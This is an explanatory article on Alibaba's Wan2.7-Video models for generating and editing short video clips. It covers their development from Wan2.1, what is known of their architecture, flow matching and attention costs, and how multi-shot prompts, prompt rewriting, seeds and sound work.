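# Wan2.7-Video: Alibaba's system for generating and editing video

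## What Wan2.7-Video is and where it came from

Wan2.7-Video is a set of four AI models that generate short video clips and edit existing ones. The Chinese technology company Alibaba released the set on 3 April 2026, two days after Wan2.7-Image, its companion for still pictures. Both dates come from Qwen Cloud's *Model releases* (2026), the changelog that Alibaba keeps for its cloud customers. Alibaba's publicity often treats the set as one model, but a customer has to choose among four, and the Manila Bulletin, in *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026), rightly described it as a suite:

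- Text-to-video (wan2.7-t2v) generates a clip from a written description. The user can add an audio file.
- Image-to-video (wan2.7-i2v) starts from a picture, which becomes the first frame of the clip. It can also fill in the footage between a first and a last frame, or carry on from the end of an existing clip.
- Reference-to-video (wan2.7-r2v) puts people, objects or places from supplied images and videos into a new clip.
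- Video editing (wan2.7-videoedit) changes an existing clip as a written instruction asks. It can also copy a movement, a special effect or a camera move from existing footage.

Together, the four models accept text, images, video and audio. They generate clips of 2 to 15 seconds at 720p or 1080p (1280 by 720 or 1920 by 1080 pixels in widescreen). Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors* announced their launch on Model Studio, Alibaba's cloud platform for AI models, and on the Wan website, with integration into its Qwen App. Alibaba has since released newer video models that generate longer clips. Wan3.0, released in August 2026, has a 30-second limit, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents*. HappyWan, released that December, has a 45-second limit, according to Yicai's *阿里巴巴新一代视频生成大模型HappyWan正式发布*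 (2026).

### Clips, shots, prompts and references

A video clip is a sequence of still frames shown fast enough to look like motion. Wan2.5-Preview, an earlier model in the line, produced video at 24 frames per second, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Yunqi Conference marks first major AI showcase, stock rallies*. A ten-second clip at that rate has 240 frames, each with about two million pixels at 1080p. The model has to generate every frame, and the frames have to be consistent with one another and match the user's request.

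The user tells the model what to produce by writing a prompt, and the model has to supply whatever the prompt leaves out. Alibaba Cloud's *Wan text-to-video API reference* (2026), the manual for the models before Wan2.7, gives a one-paragraph example. The prompt opens by specifying a low-angle, medium close-up shot with warm tones and light from the side. It describes a fox in a dark brown trench coat and a light grey fedora, who sits in a detective's office and turns yellowed pages by the light of a green desk lamp while drizzle runs down the window. The fox then raises its head, looks into the camera and says in a "smooth, cynical voice" that the case was cold.

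A shot is a stretch of video between two cuts, seen from one continuous camera view. A multi-shot video is a single generated clip with several shots joined by cuts. Alibaba's sample request for the fox specifies ten seconds of video in several shots. In Wan2.6, the customer chooses between one shot and several with a setting that overrides the prompt. If it is set to "single", the model returns one continuous shot even when the prompt specifies more. The multi-shot setting works only when prompt rewriting is on. In this optional step, a language model expands the user's text before the video model begins.

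A reference is an image or video that shows the model how a character, object or place should look. The fox's prompt specifies crimson fur and amber eyes, but many different foxes would fit that description. A picture of one particular fox narrows the choice considerably. A recording can do the same for the fox's voice timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable whatever words are spoken.

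Businesses that generate many videos do all this through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model and collect the results. Because generation is slow, the software gets a task number as soon as it sends the prompt and settings, then checks about every fifteen seconds whether the task has finished. Generation typically took one to five minutes with the models up to Wan2.6. When the video is ready, the software receives a link to the file that expires after 24 hours.

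### Why faces drift and edits spread

Within one shot, each frame closely resembles the one before it. A fox's muzzle in frame 100 has almost the same position, lighting and size as in frame 99, which makes it much easier for the model to keep the fox consistent. After a cut, the next frame may show the fox from behind, from across the room or against a bright window. Hardly any pixels carry over, but the model must still draw a fox that viewers accept as the same one. Viewers are quick to notice inconsistencies, especially in human faces, where a small change in the spacing of the eyes is enough to make someone look like a different person.

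A reference helps but isn't enough. A photograph taken from the front doesn't show the profile, the back of the head or how the face moves in speech, so the model has to invent these and keep them consistent in every shot. With several characters, the model may also mix up their features, so that two people in a scene swap jackets or one speaks with the other's voice.

Editing is also difficult because a generative model usually returns a whole new clip, including the parts that should stay the same. In ordinary software, a human editor can recolour a jacket without touching the wall behind it. A model that regenerates the clip produces the wall again too, so the wall stays the same only to the extent that the model reproduces it accurately. How well an edit preserves everything the user didn't ask to change is usually called source fidelity.

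It isn't always obvious what an edit should leave unchanged. If the instruction is to swap the fox's fedora for a bowler, the shadow the hat casts across the eyes must change too, and perhaps a faint reflection in the window, but the book spines on the shelf must stay the same. Rewriting the fox's line of dialogue is harder still, because the mouth and jaw have to move differently while the face and voice stay the same. Source fidelity isn't enough by itself, since a model that returned the clip untouched would have perfect fidelity. A fair test has to check both that the requested change happened and that the rest of the clip was preserved.

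Without an editing model, a user who dislikes one detail of a clip can only generate the whole clip again. *Wan2.7-Video实测* (2026), a hands-on review by 302.AI, named this as one of the two chief complaints about AI video, the other being that models follow complicated instructions poorly. 302.AI resells access to the models it reviews, but the complaint follows from how generation works. Each run starts from random numbers, so a second attempt tends to change everything, including the parts the user liked. Customers can fix the random seed, the number that sets the starting point, but Alibaba Cloud warns that results may still vary.

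### From Wan2.1 to Wan2.6

Alibaba had been working on both problems for some time. Alibaba Cloud (2026) dates the first Wan model to 2023 in its announcement of Wan2.7-Image. The history is better documented from early 2025, when Alibaba released Wan2.1 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's parameters and run it. The Wan Team (2025) described two versions in *Wan*, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and also released the source code. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026) dates commercial access through the API to 21 April 2025.

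Editing followed almost immediately with *VACE* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that presented a single system for creating and editing video and demonstrated it on Wan2.1. The system could remove or replace a subject, widen the picture beyond its original edges, extend a clip in time, and swap in a person or thing from a reference image. Alibaba put a version on its cloud on 19 May 2025, so a fair part of what Wan2.7-Video does existed in some form almost a year earlier. The earlier system took more work to use, though, because many of the tasks in the paper depend on a mask, which marks the region to change, or on a control signal such as a depth map or a sequence of body poses.

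Wan2.2 followed on 28 July 2025. DeepLearning.AI's *Mixture of Video Experts* also described it as an open-weights family. Alibaba claimed steadier motion, finer detail and generation up to 50% faster than with Wan2.1, but the clips on its API stayed at five seconds and had no sound. That November, Alibaba added two specialised Wan2.2 models. One transfers the movements and expressions of a person in a video to a character in a still image. The other was an early, narrow form of video editing: it replaces the main character of a video with a character from an image and keeps the scene, lighting and tone.

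Wan2.5-Preview added sound in September 2025. The Decoder reported in *Alibaba's Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* that it generated ten-second clips whose audio could include several voices, background music and sound effects. On 28 September, the Wan team announced that users could also supply an audio file to drive the video, in a post that LatestLY quoted in *WAN 2.5 Preview New Update* (2025). With speech, a character's voice had to stay consistent as well as the face, and the lips had to match the words.

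Wan2.6, released on 16 December 2025, was the first Wan version to offer multi-shot video through the API, and it raised the maximum length to 15 seconds. It also introduced the first Wan model called reference-to-video, which copied a character's appearance and voice from a supplied video into a new multi-shot clip. Alibaba pitched this to people who wanted to appear in generated videos as themselves, with their own voices, according to a press release reprinted by Mid-East.Info as *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.6 Series Enabling Everyone to Star in Videos* (2025).

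For the main text-to-video model of each generation, the progress looks like this:

| Version | On Alibaba's cloud | Clip length | Highest resolution | Sound | Several shots in a clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | April 2025 | 5 s | 720p | No | No |
| Wan2.2 | July 2025 | 5 s | 1080p | No | No |
| Wan2.5-Preview | September 2025 | 5 or 10 s | 1080p | Yes | No |
| Wan2.6 | December 2025 | 2–15 s | 1080p | Yes | Yes |
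| Wan2.7 | April 2026 | 2–15 s | 1080p | Yes | Yes |

### What was new in Wan2.7, and what Alibaba claimed for it

The measures in the table are the same in the last two rows. For the new text-to-video model, Qwen Cloud's changelog lists only new resolution options and custom aspect ratios. The main additions were in the other three models, and they mostly gave users more control.

Wan2.7's image-to-video model combines jobs that Alibaba had split between models. It can work from the first frame alone or from both the first and last frames, and it can also continue existing clips. In January 2026, customers who wanted to fix both frames still had to use a separate Wan2.2 model, while Wan2.6 worked from the first frame alone. Reference-to-video expanded from characters to what the changelog calls entities, added custom voices, and could work from a storyboard, a picture whose panels show the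 story in order. The largest change was the editing model, wan2.7-videoedit, which works from a written sentence, whereas VACE had often needed masks and pose sequences. It makes both local and global changes this way, according to Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-videoedit*, and accepts a reference image for whatever is to be swapped in. According to 302.AI, Alibaba's slogan for the release was making video as editable as a document.

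The launch announcement goes a good deal further than the changelog. These are the claims in it that matter most, all of them Alibaba Cloud's own:

1. The system covers the full creative workflow, from script to finished film. Users can generate, edit, continue and imitate video within one suite.
2. A written instruction can change any dimension of a video, including the characters' actions and appearance, the scene, the style and the way the camera films it. The lighting stays consistent through the change.
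3. Users can rewrite dialogue. The lips follow the new words and the speaker keeps the same voice.
4. Up to five distinct characters stay consistent, each with a look and a voice of their own.
5. A single prompt can yield a complete storyboard, with several shots, paced transitions and elaborate camera work such as drone dives and full circles around a subject.
6. When the model continues a clip, the user can specify the frame on which it should end, and the join is smooth, without the abrupt "braking" of earlier systems.

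Other, smaller claims include thousands of style combinations, more than 50 emotional expressions, and the use of an audio clip to change the weather in a scene.

The announcement contains no measurements for any of this. That is a little odd, because in the same text Alibaba cites blind human tests for Wan2.7-Image but nothing comparable for the video models. Early press coverage added no tests. SVG Europe, in *Alibaba introduces Wan2.7-Video model for end-to-end video creation workflows*, and the Manila Bulletin both went through Alibaba's list of features, though SVG Europe more often attributed the claims to Alibaba.

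Several of the claims are also vaguer than they sound. "Up to five" characters gives a maximum, and it would be true whether the system kept all five recognisable in nine clips out of ten or only one. "Cross-video consistency", Alibaba's phrase for the same feature, could mean that a face stays the same across the cuts within one 15-second clip, or from one clip to the next, which anyone making a longer film would need. And even if an instruction can change any dimension of a video, it may also alter parts that were meant to stay the same.

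## How the model works, as far as Alibaba has disclosed

Alibaba has published very little about how Wan2.7-Video works internally. The launch announcement has one sentence on the subject, in which Alibaba Cloud says that the system has a "novel end-to-end architecture" and was trained on "aligned video edits". The company doesn't define either phrase. Aligned edits are presumably pairs of clips, one from before an edit and one from after, that match frame by frame except for the change. "End-to-end" usually means that one network turns the inputs into the finished result with no separate tools in between, though companies use the term loosely.

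Outside researchers have not supplied the missing details. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty video models, and its table of specifications has dashes for Wan2.7's architecture and parameter count. The table lists the model as available through an API, but the text below it describes Wan2.7 as an open-weights model with a maximum resolution of 1280 by 720. The table is more believable, because its figure of 1920 by 1080 matches Alibaba's specification and the launch announcement mentions no weights to download.

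Some websites give details that are not in Alibaba's announcement. PonPon's *WAN 2.7*, for example, describes a "mixture-of-experts" transformer with 27 billion parameters and an open Apache 2.0 licence. This description may be left over from Wan2.2, which had open weights and a mixture-of-experts design. *Mixture of Video Experts* explained in 2025 that this design uses separate sub-networks for noisier and cleaner inputs.

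No technical report on Wan2.7-Video seems to have appeared by December 2026. Researchers who cite the system refer to the launch announcement instead, as in *AcoustiTrace* (2026), an August paper on the physics of generated sound, and *Causal Dioramas* (2026), a November paper on controllable video. The Wan team has kept publishing on other models. It released the *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) on music generation in July, and in September *WanPE* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) described the prompt rewriter for Wan3.0.

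The remaining sources are three documents about closely related systems: the March 2025 report on Wan2.1, the VACE paper from the same month, and the April 2026 report on Wan2.7-Image. They explain how a system of this kind can work, but any conclusion drawn from them about Wan2.7-Video is an inference.

### How Wan2.1 compresses video and reads a prompt

Wan2.1 is the most recent of Alibaba's main video generators to have a full public description. It consists of an autoencoder that compresses and restores video, a text encoder that converts the prompt into numbers, and a diffusion transformer that generates the video.

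Raw video is too large to generate directly. A five-second clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 224 million numbers. The autoencoder shrinks the height and width by a factor of eight and the time dimension by a factor of four, and it keeps 16 values at each remaining position. That leaves about 4.8 million numbers, called the clip's latents. At the end of the process, a decoder turns latents back into pixels. The encoder shrinks the first frame only in height and width, so that a still picture can pass through the same network as a one-frame video. The other 80 frames go in groups of four, which gives 21 time positions including the first frame.

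The encoder is also causal, meaning that the latents for each moment depend only on that moment and earlier ones. It can therefore process a long video without running out of memory, by working in chunks of at most four frames and carrying over a little stored information from the previous chunk.

Compression loses detail. *Wan-Image* (2026), the report on the companion image model, lists small lettering, complex textures and fine boundaries as common trouble spots, and argues that the autoencoder largely sets the upper limit on how faithful the output can be. If Wan2.7's editing model also works on latents, as seems likely, the wall behind a recoloured jacket goes through the same lossy compression as the jacket. The wall would then differ slightly from the source video even if the rest of the network left it unchanged.

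Wan2.1 processes the prompt with umT5, an existing language model with 5.3 billion parameters that turns the text into a sequence of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). *Wan* compares umT5 with two larger chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, and finds that the video network learned best from umT5. One probable reason is that umT5 interprets each word using the words on both sides of it, whereas chat models use only the words before it. But 512 tokens is only a few hundred English words, which leaves little room for a fifteen-second script with several shots and dialogue. If Alibaba has replaced any part of the 2025 design, umT5 is an obvious candidate, although nothing public confirms that it was replaced.

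The team trained Wan2.1 on long, detailed captions that another model had written for each video, but users tend to type a sentence or less. The optional prompt-rewriting step described earlier uses a model called Qwen2.5-Plus to make prompts more like those captions. In one of the team's examples, the user asks for a camera following a motorboat that is chasing dolphins. The rewritten version adds a driver in a life jacket and safety helmet, a bright blue sky with a few white clouds, and a medium tracking shot. The user asked for none of these details, but the video has to show some driver and some sky, and the rewriter specifies them in text before the video network generates the pixels.

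Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v* lists prompt rewriting among the features of the Wan2.7 text-to-video model, but the launch announcement doesn't identify the language model that does the rewriting. The choice of language model could matter a good deal. For Wan3.0, Zhu and colleagues had sixty film professionals compare videos of 5 to 15 seconds without knowing which method had produced them. The same video generator scored 33.8 out of 100 for preference with users' original requests and 50.6 with the team's largest rewriter. Differences between commercial video systems may therefore be partly due to their rewriters.

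### How flow matching turns noise into video

The diffusion transformer starts from random latents and changes them, step by step, into the latents of a plausible clip. The team trained it with a method called flow matching. Take the latents of a real clip, x₁, and an equally large set of random numbers, x₀. Then blend the two in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean clip. As t rises, the blend moves in a straight line from one to the other, so its velocity is the same all the way:

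vₜ = dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

During training, the network receives the blend, the value of t and the encoded prompt, and predicts the velocity. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and x₁ − x₀, averaged over many clips, noise samples and values of t.

Suppose one latent value is −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the real clip. A quarter of the way from noise to clip, the blend is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining three quarters of the path adds 0.9, which brings the value to 0.8, the same as in the real clip.

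When a customer asks for a new video, the network has no real clip to aim for. It starts with noise, predicts a velocity, moves the latents a short distance in that direction and predicts again, typically about 50 times. Even a straight path needs this many steps because a noisy blend could have come from many different clips, and a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of their velocities. If the prompt asks for a fox in a trench coat, the average near the start points towards a blur of all the foxes that would fit. Each step makes the latents more specific, so fewer foxes fit them and the predictions get sharper. The starting noise, which the random seed fixes, strongly influences which fox appears.

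Inside the transformer, each two-by-two patch of latents becomes one visual token. Every layer has two kinds of attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from other tokens. Self-attention connects each visual token to every other visual token in the clip, across all frames. Cross-attention connects the visual tokens to the prompt. Self-attention can help such a model keep a face the same across a cut, because tokens for the face in the second shot can draw directly on those in the first, however far apart they are on screen. The network still has to learn which distant tokens matter, and Wan2.1 was trained on short material. The team began with small still images, then added five-second clips and raised the resolution in stages to 720p.

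### Why longer clips cost so much more

Connecting everything to everything is expensive. For a clip of 1 + T frames, with height H and width W in pixels, the number of visual tokens in Wan2.1 is

(1 + T/4) × H/16 × W/16

Each 16 in the formula is the autoencoder's factor of eight multiplied by the patch width or height of two. An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720, about the longest used to train Wan2.1, comes to 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table applies the same formula to the longer clips that Wan2.7 offers.

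| Clip, if Wan2.1's design still applied | Visual tokens | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s, 16 frames a second, 720p | 75,600 | 1 |
| 15 s, 16 frames a second, 720p | 219,600 | 8.4 |
| 15 s, 30 frames a second, 720p | about 407,000 | 29 |
| 15 s, 30 frames a second, 1080p | about 920,000 | about 150 |

Wan2.1 was trained on video at 16 frames a second. Runware's *Wan2.7*, a reseller's specification, lists 30 for Wan2.7, so the last two rows are closer to what customers order. Computation in the layers between the attention steps grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so it increases just 2.9 times from the first row to the second. For long clips, though, attention dominates. The team estimated that it can take up to 95% of training time with a million tokens.

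Alibaba probably doesn't use 150 times the old amount of attention computation to generate 15-second clips at 1080p, since it has several ways to reduce the work. One is stronger compression. A comparison in *Wan-Image* lists an autoencoder from Wan2.2 that shrinks height and width by 16 instead of eight. If the transformer kept its two-by-two patches, that would cut the token count to about a quarter and the attention computation to about a sixteenth. Another is to save work between steps. The Wan2.1 team found that attention results barely change from one step to the next. Reusing some of them, together with a similar shortcut, made the 14-billion-parameter model 1.62 times as fast. A third is to generate at a lower resolution and enlarge the result, as Wan2.7-Image does for its largest pictures. Alibaba hasn't disclosed which of these Wan2.7-Video uses, so the lower rows of the table show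 the computation needed without them, which may not be what the model actually uses.

### How one network can generate and edit

To start from a picture, Wan2.1's image-to-video version receives a second set of latents alongside the noise. These come from a mostly blank video whose first frame is the user's picture. A mask, a grid of ones and zeros, marks which frames to preserve and which to generate. The model can also generate a transition between two pictures if the last frame is preserved as well, or continue a video if its opening seconds are preserved. The team trained one network on all of these jobs before refining it for each one. Wan2.7's image-to-video model also handles all of them, and this scheme would be a natural way to combine them.

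With VACE, Jiang and colleagues extended the idea to editing. They wrote every task in a single format:

V = [T; F; M]

Here T is the prompt, F is a sequence of frames and M is a sequence of masks, one for each frame. In VACE a one marks pixels to change and a zero marks pixels to keep, the reverse of the image-to-video convention. The tasks then differ only in what goes into F and M:

| Task | Frames (F) | Masks (M) |
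|---|---|---|
| Generate from text | Blank frames | All ones |
| Generate from references | Reference pictures, then blank frames | Zeros for the references, ones for the rest |
| Change a whole video | The video, or a control signal such as body poses | All ones |
| Change part of a video | The video | Ones where the change goes, zeros elsewhere |

Swapping the fox's fedora for a bowler would be the last of these. F would hold the original clip, M would have ones over the hat and ideally its shadow, and T would describe the scene with a bowler. To use a picture of a particular bowler, the user would put it before the clip, with a mask of zeros. The format's main advantage is that it can combine tasks in this way without new components.

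Before the frames (F) reach the transformer, VACE uses the masks (M) to split them into what should change, F × M, and what should stay, F × (1 − M). Jiang and colleagues argued that the network needs this separation to learn properly, because natural footage and artificial signals such as depth maps would otherwise arrive mixed together. They either retrained the whole video model on the new inputs or froze it and trained attached copies of some of its layers.

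In a user study of image-to-video generation, VACE averaged 3.24, while the best of three specialised models, CogVideoX, averaged 2.92. This is encouraging, because handling so many jobs in one network could have made it worse at each of them. However, the version in the study was built on LTX-Video, another company's model, so the result doesn't apply directly to Wan.

Alibaba's description of Wan2.7-Video as one system for generating, editing, continuing and referencing fits VACE's format well, but the format is harder to apply to the editing model, which works from a written instruction. If the user supplies no mask, the obvious input is the whole clip with a mask of all ones, and then nothing in F or M shows that the wall should stay unchanged. The network has to infer from "swap the fedora for a bowler" where the hat is, what its shadow touches and what to leave alone.

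VACE's training examples wouldn't teach this. Jiang and colleagues made them from ordinary videos, for instance by hiding an object and training the network to restore it, so the correct output was always the original footage. An ordinary video of a fox in a fedora doesn't come with a second version in which only the hat is different. Alibaba's "aligned video edits", if they are before-and-after pairs, would supply that second version. How Alibaba obtained such pairs, and how many it has, is unknown.

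### What the report on Wan2.7-Image adds

The Wan team's report on Wan2.7-Image is dated 27 April 2026, about three weeks after the video release. It covers only still images, but the two systems share a team and a version number, so it is the most recent evidence of how the team was building its models.

The biggest change from Wan2.1 is in how the model interprets a request. Wan2.7-Image combines two networks, a Planner and a Visualizer, in one transformer, with no separate text encoder like umT5. The Planner is a language model that can also interpret pictures, and the Visualizer is a diffusion transformer trained with rectified flow, the straight-line method described above. The two share attention in every layer, so the Visualizer can use the Planner's interpretation of the request and of any pictures the user supplied while it generates an image. The team trained the Planner first and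 used its attention weights to initialize the Visualizer's.

For editing, the model receives the noise-free latents of the original picture alongside the noisy latents of the new one. It labels the original with a timestep of zero, which here means "no noise", although in Wan2.1's formula t = 0 was pure noise. The label marks the original as fixed information to preserve its fine detail. If the video editing model does the same with an entire clip, it has to process twice as many tokens, which takes about four times as much attention computation. VACE avoided this by summing the source clip's tokens with the noisy ones instead of placing the two sets side by side.

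For an edit, the image model's prompt rewriter writes two fields, "common" for what should stay the same and "difference" for what should change. These written descriptions address the lack of a mask. For the fox, the common field might list the coat, the desk lamp and the book spines, and the difference field the bowler. A fast version of the rewriter takes about one second, while a slower one reasons through the composition before writing. An equivalent for video would be useful, but Alibaba hasn't described one for Wan2.7.

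Wan2.7-Image can produce a series of up to 12 related pictures, the closest thing in the report to multi-shot video. The model generates the series with attention running in both directions between all the pictures, to keep characters and style consistent. In the team's own human evaluation, around 80% of the series passed. A video model using the same technique could easily do worse, because characters in video may also have to move and speak.

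None of these documents explains how Wan2.7-Video produces speech that matches a character's lips. VACE, Wan2.7-Image and Wan2.1's text-to-video model don't produce sound. The best clue is the Wan team's work on live conversation. *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) describes a single transformer that processes text, audio and video on one shared timeline, so that it can generate speech and facial movement together. The next version, described in *Video = World + Event Stream* (2026), ran at only 640 by 368 pixels and 25 frames a second. A shared timeline would suit an "end-to-end" architecture. But Wan-Streamer appeared after Wan2.7-Video and has to respond within about half a second, while customers wait minutes for a Wan2.7-Video clip, so Alibaba may have matched speech to lips quite differently in April.

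## Generating a multi-shot story from text

Whatever design lies behind it, the text-to-video model is simple to use. It needs only a prompt, and the customer directs most of the story by what they write there. The multi-shot example in Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference*, the manual for wan2.7-t2v, is a detective story of five shots, each three seconds long. The prompt there is in Chinese, but Qianwen's *Text-to-video*, a guide on another of Alibaba's developer sites, has it in English. It opens with one sentence about the whole clip, a thrilling detective chase told in a cinematic style, and then describes the shots:

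| Shot | Time | Shot size | Picture | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 s | Wide | A detective in a black trench coat walks briskly through New York on a rainy night, under flickering neon | – |
| 2 | 3–6 s | Medium | He enters an old building, his coat soaked, and the door closes slowly behind him | – |
| 3 | 6–9 s | Close-up | His eyes are determined, and he frowns a little as he thinks | Distant sirens |
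| 4 | 9–12 s | Medium | He moves carefully along a dim hallway by torchlight | – |
| 5 | 12–15 s | Close-up | He finds a key clue, and his face lights up | – |

The clip's length, shape and resolution are set separately from the script. The manual's sample request specifies 15 seconds of widescreen video at 720p. The default length is five seconds, so a customer who sent the script without setting the length would get a five-second clip. Alibaba doesn't say whether the model would stop partway through the second shot or fit all five shots into the five seconds.

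### What each part of the prompt controls

The script follows a formula from Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide*:

Prompt = overall description + shot number + timestamp + shot content

The overall description gives the story's theme and mood. The shot numbers set the order, and the timestamps set which part of the clip each shot fills. The shot content is what the customer would write for a single shot, including actions, speech, expressions and posture.

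In the detective script, the shot content begins with the shot size, which is how much of the scene the frame takes in. A wide shot shows where the detective is, with him small against the street. A medium shot shows him from roughly the waist up, and a close-up fills the frame with his face. The script doesn't specify camera movement, so the model sets it. To control it, a customer can add a phrase such as "fixed camera" or "camera pushes in".

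The script also never describes the detective's face, age or hair, and it gives the colour of his coat only in the first shot. The model has to generate a face for him and keep it the same in every later shot. It also has to supply the clue, because the script doesn't specify one. If the plot depends on a torn photograph, the prompt has to mention it.

A script has plenty of room for such details, since Wan2.7 accepts prompts of up to 5,000 characters and the English detective script uses only about 700. Alibaba Cloud set the limit for Wan2.6 at 1,500. The system cuts off anything beyond the limit, so an overlong script would lose its ending. Five thousand characters of English is roughly a thousand tokens, about twice the capacity of Wan2.1's text encoder. Alibaba has probably enlarged or replaced that encoder, unless the rewriting step condenses long prompts first.

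### Setting the number and timing of shots

With Wan2.7, the customer controls the shot structure entirely through the prompt, in one of these ways:

- Ask for it directly, with a sentence such as "Generate a single-shot video" or "Generate a multi-shot video".
- Describe the shots with timestamps, as in the detective script.
- Leave it out, in which case the model chooses between one shot and several based on the content of the prompt.

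In Wan2.6, the separate setting that overrode the prompt was called shot_type, and it defaulted to a single shot. Qianwen has sample requests for the detective story in both versions. The Wan2.6 request has to set shot_type to "multi", while the Wan2.7 request needs only the script.

The change makes the model easier to use but removes a guarantee. Alibaba Cloud used to recommend the setting to customers who needed strict control, for example to show a product in a single shot. The setting has no effect in Wan2.7, so a company that switches models without rewriting its requests may get cuts in its product videos. It now has to ask for a single shot in every prompt and check the result. Alibaba doesn't say which instruction the model follows when a prompt includes conflicting ones, such as a script with five timestamps and a request for a single shot.

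It is also unclear how closely the model follows the timestamps. At 30 frames a second, the rate given in Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing models*, the detective story has 450 frames, and the cuts should come after frames 90, 180, 270 and 360. In its prompt guide, Alibaba Cloud tells users that they can "precisely control" the structure and duration of shots, but when explaining timestamps, it says only that they improve accuracy.

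One example in the guide, a ten-second story about an unhappy boy in a playground, has shots at 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 seconds and nothing for the seconds in between. The model has to fill those gaps, presumably by extending the shots on either side, so Alibaba evidently doesn't expect it to follow timestamps exactly. In most stories a cut that comes a few frames late does no harm, but it matters more when the cut has to match a beat of music or a word of narration.

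Shots can differ in length. Another of Alibaba's sample scripts, a tour of a garden in a futuristic city, has two two-second shots followed by two three-second shots. Alibaba doesn't mention a maximum number of shots or give figures for how the results change as a script adds more. Instead of writing out the sequence, customers can give the reference-to-video model a storyboard picture.

### What prompt rewriting may do to a timed script

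Prompt rewriting is on by default. Alibaba Cloud says that it greatly improves videos made from short prompts but makes the wait longer. A language model can add events and music as well as visual details like those in the motorboat example. In the prompt guide's example of how customers can expand a prompt themselves, Alibaba's qwen3.6-plus model turns "A kitten plays with a snowball in the snow" into a scene in which the snowball breaks and the kitten sneezes, with a nursery-rhyme piano score.

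That is useful to someone who has only a one-sentence idea. But the detective script is already detailed, and each shot lasts only three seconds. If the rewriter had the detective shake out his coat and glance up the stairs in the second shot, the action might no longer fit before the cut. The rewriter could also merge two shots, move a timestamp or add music that the customer doesn't want. It might also help, for example by repeating the black trench coat in every shot or specifying what the clue is. Alibaba hasn't published the rewriter's instructions for Wan2.7, so outsiders can't tell how closely it preserves times and wording.

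Alibaba's advice on prompt rewriting is mixed. Qianwen recommends it for multi-shot videos, to improve the shot descriptions, and the sample requests for the detective story turn it on. The prompt guide recommends it for short prompts, but tells customers who need precise control to write out the full formula. Alibaba Cloud turns rewriting off in a sample request to the reference-to-video model that combines several references.

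Customers can't read the rewritten prompt, which makes problems hard to trace. Up to Wan2.5, the API returned the text that the video model had used. Alibaba Cloud dropped this for Wan2.6, and the Wan2.7 manual lists the original prompt among the results but not the rewritten one. If the finished story has a sixth shot or no sirens, the rewriter or the video model could equally be the cause. A customer can compare several clips made from the script with rewriting on to several made with it off, but one of each isn't enough, since any two runs differ anyway.

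For a carefully timed script, it is probably better to have a language model expand it first, correct the result by hand, and submit it with rewriting off. Turning rewriting off disabled multi-shot video in Wan2.6, but the Wan2.7 manual lists no such restriction.

### Negative prompts and seeds

The negative prompt is a second text of up to 500 characters that lists what the video shouldn't contain. In the manual's example, the main prompt describes a kitten running in the moonlight and the negative prompt is "flower". Customers can also list common faults, such as extra fingers or poor proportions.

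Diffusion models usually handle a negative prompt by making two predictions at every step, v₊ from the main prompt and v₋ from the negative one. They then combine the two:

v = v₋ + s · (v₊ − v₋)

Here s is a number greater than 1. If the two predictions for some latent value are 1.2 and 1.0, and s is 5, the result is 2.0. The formula exaggerates the difference between the predictions, which pushes the picture towards the kitten and away from flowers. Alibaba hasn't confirmed that Wan2.7 works this way.

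A request has only one negative prompt, which applies to the whole clip. The customer could use it to keep umbrellas out of the detective story, but not to keep neon out of the hallway while allowing it in the street. For that, they would have to describe the lighting they want in each shot.

The seed can be any whole number from 0 to 2,147,483,647, and the system picks one at random if the customer doesn't supply one. Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same result, and Alibaba Cloud's only explanation is that generation is probabilistic.

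This has several likely causes. The rewriter is a language model and may word the script differently each time, which would give the video network a different prompt. Even with rewriting off, graphics chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order between runs. That slightly changes the rounding, and small differences can grow over dozens of steps. Alibaba may also update the model between runs. The manual's sample request reduces that risk by specifying a snapshot, a fixed version of the model dated 12 June 2026.

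Keeping the seed fixed is also a poor way to make a small change. If the customer keeps the seed but changes the coat from black to brown in the prompt, generation starts from the same noise, but the network's predictions differ from the first step. The street and the detective's face may change along with the coat.

### Generated and supplied sound

Wan2.7's text-to-video clips have sound by default, and the manual lists no setting to turn it off. For silent video, Alibaba Cloud suggests an older, cheaper Wan2.2 model, though a customer could also delete the soundtrack.

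If the customer doesn't supply an audio file, the model generates music, effects or voices to fit the picture. The only sound the detective script mentions is the sirens, so the model chooses the sounds of the rain, the footsteps and the door, along with any music. A customer who wants more control can describe the sound in the prompt. For a voice, Alibaba Cloud recommends giving the line and the speaker's emotion, tone, speed, timbre and accent. For an effect, it recommends describing the material, the action and the surroundings, such as a small glass ball dropping onto a wooden floor with a thud in a quiet room.

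Dialogue also has to fit the length of the shot. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, three seconds is enough for seven or eight words. The detective could say "It was her all along", but he wouldn't have time to explain how he knows. The fox's line about the cold case has 24 words and would take nearly ten seconds, almost all of that clip.

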